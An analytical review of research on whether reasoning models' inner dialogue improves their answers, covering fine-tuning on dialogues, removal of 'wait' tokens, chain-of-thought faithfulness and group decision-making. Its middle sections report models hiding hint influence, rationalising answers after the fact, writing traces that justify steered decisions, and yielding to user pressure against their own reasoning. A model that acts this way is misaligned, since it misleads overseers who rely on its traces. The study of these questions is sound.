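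Almost nine in ten of the positive roles in R1's traces are agreement. A trace is likely to contain "Yes, that works" when something has worked, as in the steered Countdown trace, where "Yes, that's it!" comes right after the solution. Such agreement would predict a correct answer very well without helping to produce it. The regression cannot separate remarks that lead to success from remarks that follow it, so even the 20% may overstate what the dialogue contributes.

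The size of the share is also uncertain because Kim and colleagues report two values for the direct effect of being a reasoning model, the part that none of the measured behaviours explains. It is 0.06 in the text of their supplement and 0.253 in their table of coefficients. The paths through social behaviour add up to 0.08, which is 24% of the combined effects if the table is right and 57% if the text is. The 24% figure fits the claim of "more than 20%", while 57% is closer to the "over 60%" in the later abstract on Google's research site, though that figure may come from a different analysis.

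Evans and colleagues combine results from two studies when they write that conversational structure "causally" accounts for the models' advantage. The steering experiment shows a causal effect, but on a small model's Countdown score rather than on the advantage of R1 and QwQ. The regression does examine that advantage, but it shows only correlations and, if the table of coefficients is right, leaves most of the advantage unexplained.

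### Learning from dialogue and from monologue

The second experiment is closer to a direct test of dialogue. Kim and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write solutions to the same 600 problems in two styles. One style was a discussion among two to four characters with stated personalities, and the other was a single voice working through the problem. All of the solutions were correct. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small model, each on 500 examples of a different style, and kept the rest for validation. They then trained both copies with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

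The copies trained on dialogue learned faster. After 40 steps, the Qwen model reached about 38% with dialogue and 28% with monologue, while a model with no fine-tuning was still at about 6%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gap grew from 11% against 5% after 70 steps to 40% against 18% after 150.

The Qwen figures suggest that most of the early gain came from training on worked solutions in either style. The monologue-trained model gained about 22 points, and the dialogue-trained model gained 10 more than that. The two models later converged, so for Qwen, dialogue brought faster learning but little or no lasting improvement. Kim and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They write in the main text that dialogue-trained models reach a higher final accuracy, but in a figure caption that both kinds "eventually converge". The Llama result is stronger evidence of a lasting benefit.

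They matched the problems and the correct answers, so neither group saw better solutions. But in the three pairs of examples that they print in full, the dialogue is always longer. For Llama, they merged the characters' lines into a single block to make the lengths comparable, but they describe no such step for Qwen. Length is probably not the main explanation, though, because Gandhi and colleagues found that filler of the same length did not help Llama.

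A more serious difference is that in two of the examples the dialogue includes a mistake and its correction, while the monologue goes straight to the solution. One of the printed problems asks for two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly discards the pair 2 and 7, the second objects that these numbers have no common factor, and the first accepts the objection, which leads to the right answer, 72. In a shorter example, for Countdown, the dialogue first reaches 20 instead of the target, 32, and then corrects the calculation.

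So the dialogues teach a model to recover from errors, while the monologues mostly show it work with no errors to recover from. This could explain the whole difference. Gandhi and colleagues taught the same Llama model to check and backtrack using single-voice solutions, and it went on to match Qwen's accuracy of about 60%. The two experiments used different examples, so their scores are not directly comparable, but training on a single voice was evidently enough to produce a large gain.

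The experiment lacks a third set of examples, in which a single voice makes the same mistakes as the characters and corrects them in the same places. If models trained on that set learned as fast as those trained on dialogue, the benefit would come from recovering from mistakes. If they learned more slowly, assigning the objection to another character would also help. A rougher test could use the existing data. In another printed dialogue, three characters follow a series of ball swaps by taking turns to report one swap each. Nobody disagrees, and apart from the odd remark like "Good idea to use a visual", it is a monologue with speaker labels. Training one model on dialogues like this and another on dialogues with real objections would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the disagreement.

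Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to another subject. They fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues and then used reinforcement learning to train them to judge claims from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, as true, half true or false. These models improved faster at first than models with no fine-tuning, even though the dialogues were about arithmetic. But the test had no group fine-tuned on monologues. Monologue examples also gave Qwen a large head start on Countdown, so they might have done the same here.

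### Taking reflection away

If the inner dialogue contributes much to the answers, removing it should make them worse. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) tests a simple version of this by making "wait", "hmm" and similar tokens practically impossible for models to choose. Across five families of R1-style models, traces became 27% to 51% shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. The models could still reconsider in other words, but many of the most conversational moments in a trace can evidently be removed without making the answers much worse. Similarly, in a training run by Kou and colleagues, "wait" disappeared while accuracy rose.

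In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used a program that could keep their model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" to the trace when the model was about to stop. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%. The test had only 30 problems, so the model solved about two more. Adding the word also gave the model more time to work, so the gain may have come from a longer search rather than a second opinion.

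A third approach is to look at what a model does after reaching its first answer. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Liwei Kang and colleagues did this for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The models often kept reflecting, but this rarely changed their first answer. The researchers then trained models on traces with different amounts of reflection. More reflection in the training traces improved accuracy, mainly by making the first answer right more often and much less by helping the models correct a wrong one. This matters for Kim's fine-tuning experiment, because a model may learn to solve problems better from argumentative examples without relying on argument when it solves them.

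Reflection before the first answer is a different matter. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, describes a way to measure how much a single sentence in a trace matters. They cut the trace off just before the sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and compared the final answers in continuations that kept the sentence's meaning with those in continuations that went another way. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and turned back, tended to affect the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. This is some of the better evidence for the usefulness of second thoughts, because it measures their effect on the answer instead of counting them. But a plan and a change of plan can both come from one point of view. (Whether such sentences report the grounds on which the model really decides is a separate question.)

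### When hesitation goes with wrong answers

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) treat much of what Kim's judge would count as conversation as a fault, which they call overthinking. They searched traces for phrases that express doubt ("wait, no"), abandon an approach ("let me try another way") or point out a contradiction ("can't be right"). In every model they tested, phrases that abandon an approach were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. In 960 traces from a four-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, accuracy fell steadily as the traces got longer. Even among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more contradictions and more repeated calculations.

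This does not show that hesitation causes errors. Hard problems lead to both long, hesitant traces and wrong answers, so hesitation and errors would be correlated even if every hesitation helped. The 960 traces are 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so sorting them by length puts many attempts at the hardest problems in the longest group.

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this for people and for six reasoning models, including R1 and QwQ. The main test was H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a grid. Overall, people's right and wrong attempts lasted about equally long, but on any given puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. The overall comparison hid this difference because people solved the easy puzzles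 both quickly and often.

For the models the pattern was reversed, and failed attempts had longer traces than successful attempts at the same puzzle. When Wang also held length constant, failed traces still contained more words like "wait", "actually" and "hmm", about 0.43 more per 1,000 characters. So difficulty in general does not explain the link between hesitation and error. The results were less clear on Cortes, a test of relational reasoning. When Wang analysed the models separately from the people, successful traces on that test were longer, though each model made only five to eight errors. Failed traces on Cortes were notably repetitive.

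The regression on R1, QwQ and the ordinary models is consistent with this. Accuracy was about nine points lower for traces twice as long, with the problem and the other measured behaviours held constant.

Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove all the confounding. Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between models, and a puzzle may be easy for one and hard for another. A model that has not found the answer may also keep going and express doubt, while one that has found it can stop. In that case, failure produces the hesitation. These studies therefore give no good reason to think that inner dialogue generally makes answers worse. They do show that a trace full of doubts and fresh starts often means the model is stuck, so the amount of dialogue is a poor measure of reasoning quality.

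Lee and colleagues then changed the training, and their results are better evidence about cause. They looked for traces in which a model states the right answer, goes on reflecting and finishes with a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises the whole trace, including the part that reached the right answer. Their method divides the trace wherever the model commits to an answer, then rewards the stretches that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one.

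Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose modestly, from 57.0% to 57.5% with a standard training algorithm and from 58.1% to 59.5% with a version that Liu and colleagues had corrected for length bias. The gains were uneven, and on the 2025 AIME the combination with the corrected algorithm did almost three points worse than that algorithm alone. Simply rewarding short correct traces instead lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME to 58.5%, compared with 61.8% for standard training, so some of the reflection it discouraged had probably been useful.

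The new method made the reward depend on what the model's reflection led to. Compared with standard training, it produced correct traces with fewer abandoned approaches but about twice as many cases in which the model identified a contradiction and then resolved it (0.92 per trace compared with 0.47). Kim's judge would probably count an abandoned approach as a perspective shift and a contradiction as a conflict, whether or not either led to progress.

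## Does the written dialogue match what the model computes?

Text can help a model reach an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. In the traces that Lee and colleagues' method produced, for example, the model identifies a contradiction and then resolves it, which looks like reasoning that contributed to the answer. But what reads as a disagreement between two voices may not correspond to a disagreement in the model's computation.

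### What a written disagreement might be

A trace may serve as working memory. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating the trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a narrative about the model's reasoning. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it with a person thinking out loud, where each spoken step feeds back into the reasoning. On this view, a written objection would change what the model does next, but a single reasoner could have produced it.

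The text may also matter mainly because writing it gives the model more computation before it answers. A network does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a model that writes 500 tokens before its answer runs 500 more times than one that answers immediately. Some of that extra computation could help with the problem whatever the words are. If that is the main benefit, replacing a written objection with other text of the same length would make little difference.

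The model may also choose an answer first and then write text that leads up to it. An objection in such a text would be staged, because the answer never depended on whether the objection succeeded. A model could use its trace in all of these ways within one page, so evidence about one passage or one kind of problem does not establish how the model uses its trace in others.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

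The best-known way to test faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of questions that differed only in some biasing feature. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The feature changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result rules out a simple chain in which the question determines the reasoning trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

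Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that these models also used hints without mentioning them. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion. The models followed a hint to a wrong answer 10,506 times. In 11.8% of those cases, they mentioned the hint in neither the trace nor the answer text.

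So the hint usually did appear somewhere, often only in the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. The trace is what matters for the question of inner dialogue, and the traces did fairly well by this measure. But a trace that mentions a hint may not show how much the hint influenced the answer. A trace could mention the professor's opinion, go on to a long argument between options B and C, and end with C, even though the opinion alone had determined the answer.

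*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test counts every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, which assumes that one could write out a network's computation as a step-by-step narrative. The objection is fair, since a trace can leave out one influence and still report others correctly.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports a clearer sign that reasons can come after the answer. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both, with a superficially coherent argument for each. The most likely explanation is that the models were already leaning towards "yes" and then produced arguments for it. Mercier and Sperber think people also often settle on an answer before finding reasons for it.

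### Traces with the wrong content

Researchers can rarely check a trace in ordinary language line by line, so a group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University trained small models on problems where a program can check it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example included a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, explored the maze. After 500,000 examples, a model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 10.0% for one trained on the solutions alone.

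They then paired each maze with the trace, or search record, from a different maze. A model trained on these examples solved 83.3% of mazes, although none of the traces it produced was valid for the maze it was solving. The advantage was larger with training mazes of a second type. On test mazes unlike those in training, the model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%, and the model trained on correct traces solved 62.1%.

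Reinforcement learning did not make the traces more valid either. One model that had started from correct traces improved from solving 56.2% of its mazes to 89.1%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a similar result for question answering, where models fine-tuned on incorrect traces did better than models fine-tuned on correct ones.

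These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a trace serves as working memory, because the record of another maze contains nothing the model needs to remember. They fit better with the idea that a trace allows extra computation, though the swapped records may also have helped by changing what the model learned during training. The results concern small networks and a search log, not a large model's prose. When Gandhi and colleagues used worked solutions written in words, wrong solutions helped but filler did not, so the content mattered in that case even though it did not have to be correct.

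In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, found a limit to what irrelevant traces can do. They used synthetic word problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of organs in a salt marsh. First they trained a model on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations. It got 58.0% of problems with 23 operations right, and on the hardest problems 31.6% of the right answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a reader skimming the trace would not notice. For example, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still reach the right sum because both numbers are 21.

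The researchers then trained models on swapped traces. These models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only about 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On even longer problems, they did barely better than a program that always answers zero, which scores about 15%.

### What has to pass through the text

This decline supports the main reply to the sceptics, which is that on problems too hard to solve without writing, the text must carry real computation. The reason lies in how the network is built. Activity at each token passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from lower layers, at the same token or at earlier ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a word in the text. Suppose that one trip through the layers has room for at most d steps that depend on one another, and that a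 problem takes s such steps. The number of intermediate results that must go through the text is then

k ≥ s/d − 1

If the model has room for 6 steps and the problem needs 15, k is at least 1.5, so the model has to write down at least two intermediate results. A trace about a different problem cannot contain those results. It only gives the network more room for calculations that can run in parallel, which would explain why swapped traces worked for short problems and failed for long ones.

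The mazes are harder to explain in this way. Their answers are long lists of moves, and each move becomes input to the bottom layer once the model writes it, so perhaps the model did some of the computation while writing the answer. But the model trained on solutions alone could use its answers in the same way, and it did badly.

The argument also does not guarantee that a reader can recognise what passes through the text. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled a tenth of the material in the training traces, the model still solved 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, about the same as after training on clean traces (83.3%), although none of its traces passed the check. With 30% scrambled, accuracy fell to 43.5%, so the model could evidently use a damaged record as long as the damage was small.

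Moreover, later steps need the results of earlier ones. In the Countdown puzzle with the target of 75, they need the result that 46 and 54 make 100. The argument gives no reason to think that they also need the phrase "another idea" before it, or a second voice to suggest the sum. It supports the faithfulness of the written calculations more than that of the dialogue.

METR concludes from its experiments that a trace might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, even if it doesn't contain everything that affected a decision.

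### When the model settles on its answer

If models need to write out their reasoning only for hard problems, the answer should be present inside the network early for easy problems and form gradually for hard ones. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested this on R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity which of four options it would finally choose. They also had another language model read each unfinished trace and report whether the trace had reached an answer.

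On MMLU, which largely tests recall of facts, the probes were accurate from the start, well before the reader could find an answer in the text. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probes and the reader improved at about the same pace. The researchers measured the mismatch as the average difference in slope between the two accuracy curves. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged noticeably behind the probes even on the hard questions.

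One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". R1 wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe gave R1's final choice a probability above 90% before the first word of the trace, and this estimate did not change. A judge that counts perspectives might find several in such a trace, even though weighing them did not decide the answer.

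Boppana and colleagues then counted backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in the traces. These resemble what Kim's judge counts as conflicts and perspective shifts. In 215 of 522 traces that R1 wrote for MMLU questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. These traces contained 0.015 reconsiderations per step, and the others 0.033. The researchers take the difference to mean that the changes of direction in a trace are genuine, and write in their abstract that these changes occur "almost exclusively" where the probes show large shifts in belief.

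These figures are less one-sided than that, because if settled and unsettled traces had equally many steps, about a quarter of all reconsiderations would come from traces in which the answer was never in doubt. Question difficulty also confounds the comparison, since a hard question can both lower the probe's confidence and add doubt to the text without either causing the other.

The team looked for a tighter link by checking whether written reconsiderations tend to come within ten steps of a jump in the probe's estimate. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as frequent after a jump as at other times. On GPQA Diamond this pattern disappeared, and for GPT-OSS the reconsideration seemed to come before the jump. The results also changed a good deal when the researchers varied the window and the size of jump that counted.

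Some decisions seem to form before the reasoning trace starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues used a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then shifted the activity along the direction the probe had identified. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the trace that followed often justified the new decision. Because the researchers changed the decision themselves, this is better evidence than any correlation that a trace can justify a decision already made.

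*Why2Speak* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in a model that has to choose between acting and abstaining. Probes predicting the decision a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the text alone did just as well. At the end of the reasoning, the probe score rose to 0.976. Whether a model decides before writing its reasoning therefore depends on the model and the decision.

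Probes can also mislead, because a researcher with a single probe could easily mistake a model's next word for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activity must contain what it needs to write that name. They used artificial problems in which the text discusses several candidates. At the token before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but another identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, when chance would give 18.6%.

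This probably does not undo the findings in *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested a thinking model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. But their warning matters when looking for rival hypotheses inside a model. If a candidate becomes readable only one word before its name appears, this shows only that the model can write the name, not that it was weighing the candidate beforehand.

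### Removing a sentence

Resampling, the method of *Thought Anchors*, needs no probe, because it compares the answers that a model reaches with and without a given sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures the importance of a sentence by how far the final answers move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions:

importance = Σ p′(a) ln( p′(a) / p(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence is present, and p′(a) is the share when another thought replaces it. Suppose the model answers B in 80% of continuations and C in 20% when a certain objection is present, and each in 50% without it. The objection's importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22, compared with 0 for an objection that didn't change these shares.

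*Thought Anchors* found that plans and doubts affect the answer more, on average, than other sentences do, and the same was true in the distilled Llama model that Kim and colleagues steered. A doubt in a trace can therefore change the answer, so the model does not always settle on one before writing. The averages do not show how many individual doubts have this effect. In an MMLU trace where the model had already settled on its answer, many doubts would presumably have an effect close to zero.

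When researchers remove an idea from a trace, it often comes back a few sentences later in other words. *Thought Branches* therefore also measures the effect on the answer when the idea stays out of the trace altogether. If an objection comes back after every deletion, no single sentence is its source. It could come from a lasting representation inside the network, as one would expect of a real opposing position, or from the problem itself, which would lead any competent solver to the same objection again.

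### A right trace and a wrong answer

An answer may not follow from its trace, even when the trace is good. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without giving new evidence. The challenges included remarks such as "Are you sure?", appeals to experts, and suggested wrong answers. For each question that a model first got right and later got wrong, they examined the trace from the round in which the answer first changed.

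With Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, the trace still reached the right answer in 50.7% of 67 such cases on a set of general-knowledge questions, and in 50.0% of 40 cases on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. With thinking switched off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. One question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", the trace went through the options again and ended on C, which was correct, but the model then answered D.

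Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates this gap between trace and answer. A less alarming reading of their figures is that thinking protected the trace very well and the answer somewhat less well. On the general-knowledge questions, thinking reduced the rate at which answers gave way from 30.1% to 12.0%. Multiplying the rates shows that cases with a right trace and a wrong answer rose from about 4% to 6%, while cases in which both were wrong fell from about 26% to 6%.

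A language model read the traces and assigned the labels. GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with 86 of 100 labels of this kind and found no clear conclusion in 13. In 84% of the cases, the right letter was also the most probable one just before the model answered, so some of the wrong answers may be due to chance in sampling. But chance does not explain why the wrong answers clustered in rounds where the user had proposed a particular wrong option.

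This failure is different from staging. The trace may contain a real dispute that reaches the right answer, after which the model adopts the view of the user, who took no part in it. In an attempted fix, the model rewrote its answer to match the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and harmed 56%. By then the traces contained both the user's suggestion and the right answer, and the model often adopted the suggestion.

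### Personality and expertise inside the network

A probe for the final answer can show whether a model has settled on an answer, but not whether two perspectives contributed to it. Kim and colleagues looked for separate perspectives among the internal features of the distilled Llama model. They used a language model to sort the features in their dictionary into those related to personality, those related to expertise, and the rest. They then strengthened feature 30939, the feature for conversational surprise, and counted how many different features became active in each trace.

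For the same problem and the same length of trace, steering activated about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features. The team also measured how evenly the activity was spread, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that belongs to feature i. Entropy is low when a few features dominate and high when many have similar shares. It rose by 0.26 for the personality features and by 0.10 for the expertise features.

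So the steered model did use a wider range of features, and not merely because it wrote more. It is much less clear that these features amount to personalities or experts. One feature that became more active represents informal expressions of confusion or frustration, so it would be active whenever the text sounds frustrated, whether one solver is stuck or a second character is complaining. Countdown requires only arithmetic, so the hundreds of additional expertise features cannot all represent knowledge the model was applying to the puzzle. Unreliable labels, such as those of the features that appear on both lists, may explain part of the increase.

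Both measures also ignore order. Shuffling the tokens, along with the record of which features were active at each one, would not change the number of active features or their entropy. But perspectives depend on which features are active together and when. If a cautious checker and a bold proposer take turns, the checker's features should become active together, give way to the proposer's, and later return together. A trace in which the same features turned on and off at random would score just as high. Researchers could test for this pattern using the same recordings, kept in order.

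*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer tool for finding concepts that a model could put into words but has not yet written. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens estimates the average effect of an internal activation, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. This identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

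Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed architecture of the brain. On this theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and inaccessible, and a small privileged part becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. The paper gives the example of a reader whose posture is adjusted by automatic circuits while they deliberately plan where to go shopping. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary is informed criticism, not a replication. They helped develop the theory that inspired the work, and they wrote at Anthropic's invitation while the report was still changing, partly in response to their own queries.

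If Gurnee and colleagues are right about the J-space, researchers could look there for an objection before the model writes it down. Finding two incompatible answers there at once, well before either appeared in the text, would support the interpretation that several lines of thought merge into one trace. It would not show that there are two reasoners, because a single reasoner can have two answers in mind, just as a chess player can consider two moves. The warning from Han and colleagues applies here too, since what a model is poised to verbalise includes the next word.

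### What would count as two positions

In the chemistry trace, R1 recalls how a compound with a benzene ring behaves, then objects that its own ingredient has no benzene ring. To show that these lines reflect two positions inside the model, a researcher would first have to find one pattern of activity that accompanies the analogy and a different one that accompanies the objection. Each pattern should still be detectable after the sentence expressing it ends and the text turns to something else. If the positions belong to lasting reasoners, such as one who recalls and one who checks, the same patterns should also appear on other problems.

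It would also have to be possible to alter the patterns behind the objection and the analogy separately. Weakening the objection's pattern should remove the objection, however it is worded, and leave the analogy intact. Weakening the analogy's pattern should remove the analogy and leave the objection intact. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation, and they require both because one alone could mean only that one function is easier to disrupt than the other. Steering feature 30939 is far from showing this separation, since it increased questions, conflicts, reconciliations and checks all at once.

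Finally, each position should be able to change the answer. Strengthening the analogy should make the product it favours more likely, and strengthening the objection should make it less likely. The researcher would have to test this once with the text held fixed and once with the model free to write, to separate the effect of the position from the effect of its words. Esakkiraja and colleagues did something similar with a single decision. If a second position had been present in their models, one would expect the trace to contain objections when they intervened to reverse the decision. Often it contained reasons for the reversal instead.

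## Can one model hold more than one perspective?

Even if researchers found two separate positions inside a model, the model might not benefit from them the way a group benefits from having different people. People who discuss a problem usually know different things and make different mistakes, and a person who raises an objection tends to repeat it until somebody answers. All the voices in a reasoning trace come from one network, so it is unclear which of these advantages they can have.

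### Different information

If one doctor has examined a patient and another has studied the scan, each knows something the other could not work out by thinking alone. The voices in a model's reasoning trace share one prompt and one set of parameters, so none has information that the others lack. A model that can search the web or run a program does get new information, but it could get the same information with one voice.

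Changing viewpoint can change what the model recalls. A model does not always produce a fact it has learned when that fact is relevant, and a line that starts "a chemist would object that" may make a piece of chemistry more probable than a line that starts "so". This benefit is real but limited to what the model has learned.

Groups of people often fail to benefit from their members knowing different things. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus gave the members of small groups different facts about some candidates, so that a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. The groups mostly failed to do so, whether or not their members had disagreed beforehand.

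### Errors that do not coincide

Even people with the same information can gain from each other if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose that n people estimate a quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance s, and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the average error is

(1/n²) × (ns + n(n − 1)rs) = s(r + (1 − r)/n)

The term ns comes from the individual errors, and n(n − 1)rs comes from the pairs. With s = 1, averaging five estimates cuts the variance to 0.2 if the errors are unrelated, but only to 0.84 if r is 0.8.

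| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

If each person's estimate has variance s and any two estimates have correlation r, the variance of the average never falls below rs, however many people take part. The average of n such estimates has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so five estimates with r at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent estimates.

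When one model answers the same question several times, its answers vary by chance, but some errors recur because of its training. Imagine two models that each get 70% of questions right with a single attempt. The first has an independent 70% chance of being right on every attempt at every question, so a majority vote over five attempts gets 84% right. The second always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the rest, so it would still get 70% after a thousand attempts. The correlation r between attempts, measured by whether each is right or wrong, is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Real models lie somewhere in between.

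Voices in one trace are probably more alike than separate attempts, because an early mistake can distort everything the model writes after it. But a voice that opposes an earlier estimate may err in the opposite direction, which makes r negative. People improved their estimates of dates this way, by arguing against their own first guesses. With two estimates and r at −0.5, the variance of their average falls to 0.25, half of what two independent estimates would give.

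### When one objection is enough

Averaging gives every view the same weight, whether or not there is a good reason for it. Argument can do better by weighing the reasons. If a hundred mathematicians accept a proof and one of them then finds a false line in it, her finding outweighs the other ninety-nine's acceptance.

This works when an answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a Countdown puzzle, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that most of them succeed is only 16%, but the chance that at least one does is 83%, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can recognise a correct equation.

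Most checking is less reliable than that. Let p be the chance that a proposal is right, and suppose that a critic objects to a share c of the wrong proposals and, by mistake, to a share f of the right ones. Among the proposals that survive, the odds of being right are

p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − c)

If half the proposals are right and the critic objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, the odds that a surviving proposal is right are 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which means 69% of the surviving proposals are right. If the critic instead shares most of the proposer's misconceptions and objects to only 15% of the wrong proposals, the odds drop to 0.9/0.85, and 51% of the surviving proposals are right, barely more than the 50% before any criticism.

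Correlated errors therefore make arguing between perspectives less effective, as well as averaging their answers, but they matter more for some mistakes than others. A model that writes 7 × 8 = 54 has probably made a slip, and will often get 56 when it recalculates. A model that has learned a false rule of chemistry will tend to apply it both when proposing an answer and when checking one. A second perspective from the same model should therefore be good at catching slips but poor at catching misconceptions.

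Researchers could test whether inner dialogue adds anything beyond extra attempts by having a model answer each question many times with only brief working. On some questions its wrong answers would vary, and on others it would give the same wrong answer nearly every time. Extra attempts could correct the varied errors but not the repeated ones, so inner dialogue would add something only if it corrected the repeated ones too.

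### Sincere and played dissent

People can also disagree without meaning it. Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured plan regardless of their own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent much of her career comparing devil's advocates with real dissenters.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. Each participant considered a case about compensation and favoured a low sum. She learned that two others agreed with her, and that a third person, B, either agreed as well or argued for a high sum. In some groups the high sum was presented as B's own opinion, and in others the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's preprogrammed arguments were the same in both cases, so only their apparent sincerity differed. Afterwards each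 participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and noted which were her own and which came from others.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that people in an earlier study had responded to a devil's advocate mainly by finding more support for what they already thought. The advocate's real opinion was unknown in that study, so the new one compared a sincere minority with three kinds of advocate: one known to hold the assigned position, one known not to hold it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the three.

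Even the advocate who really held the assigned view did worse, so belief was evidently not enough if the person was also performing a role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

Assigned dissent can still be useful. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared two formal methods of introducing dissent in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. Because the dissent was assigned in both methods, the experiment cannot show how sincere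 dissent would compare.

A prompt that tells a model to criticise its own answer is clearly an appointment of this kind. An unprompted "wait, this ring is not aromatic" in a reasoning trace is a less clear case. Nobody assigned the objection, and nothing in the text marks it as a performance. Nemeth's identical arguments lost force because of what listeners believed about the speaker, so there is no obvious reason why an unlabelled objection should lose force in the same way.

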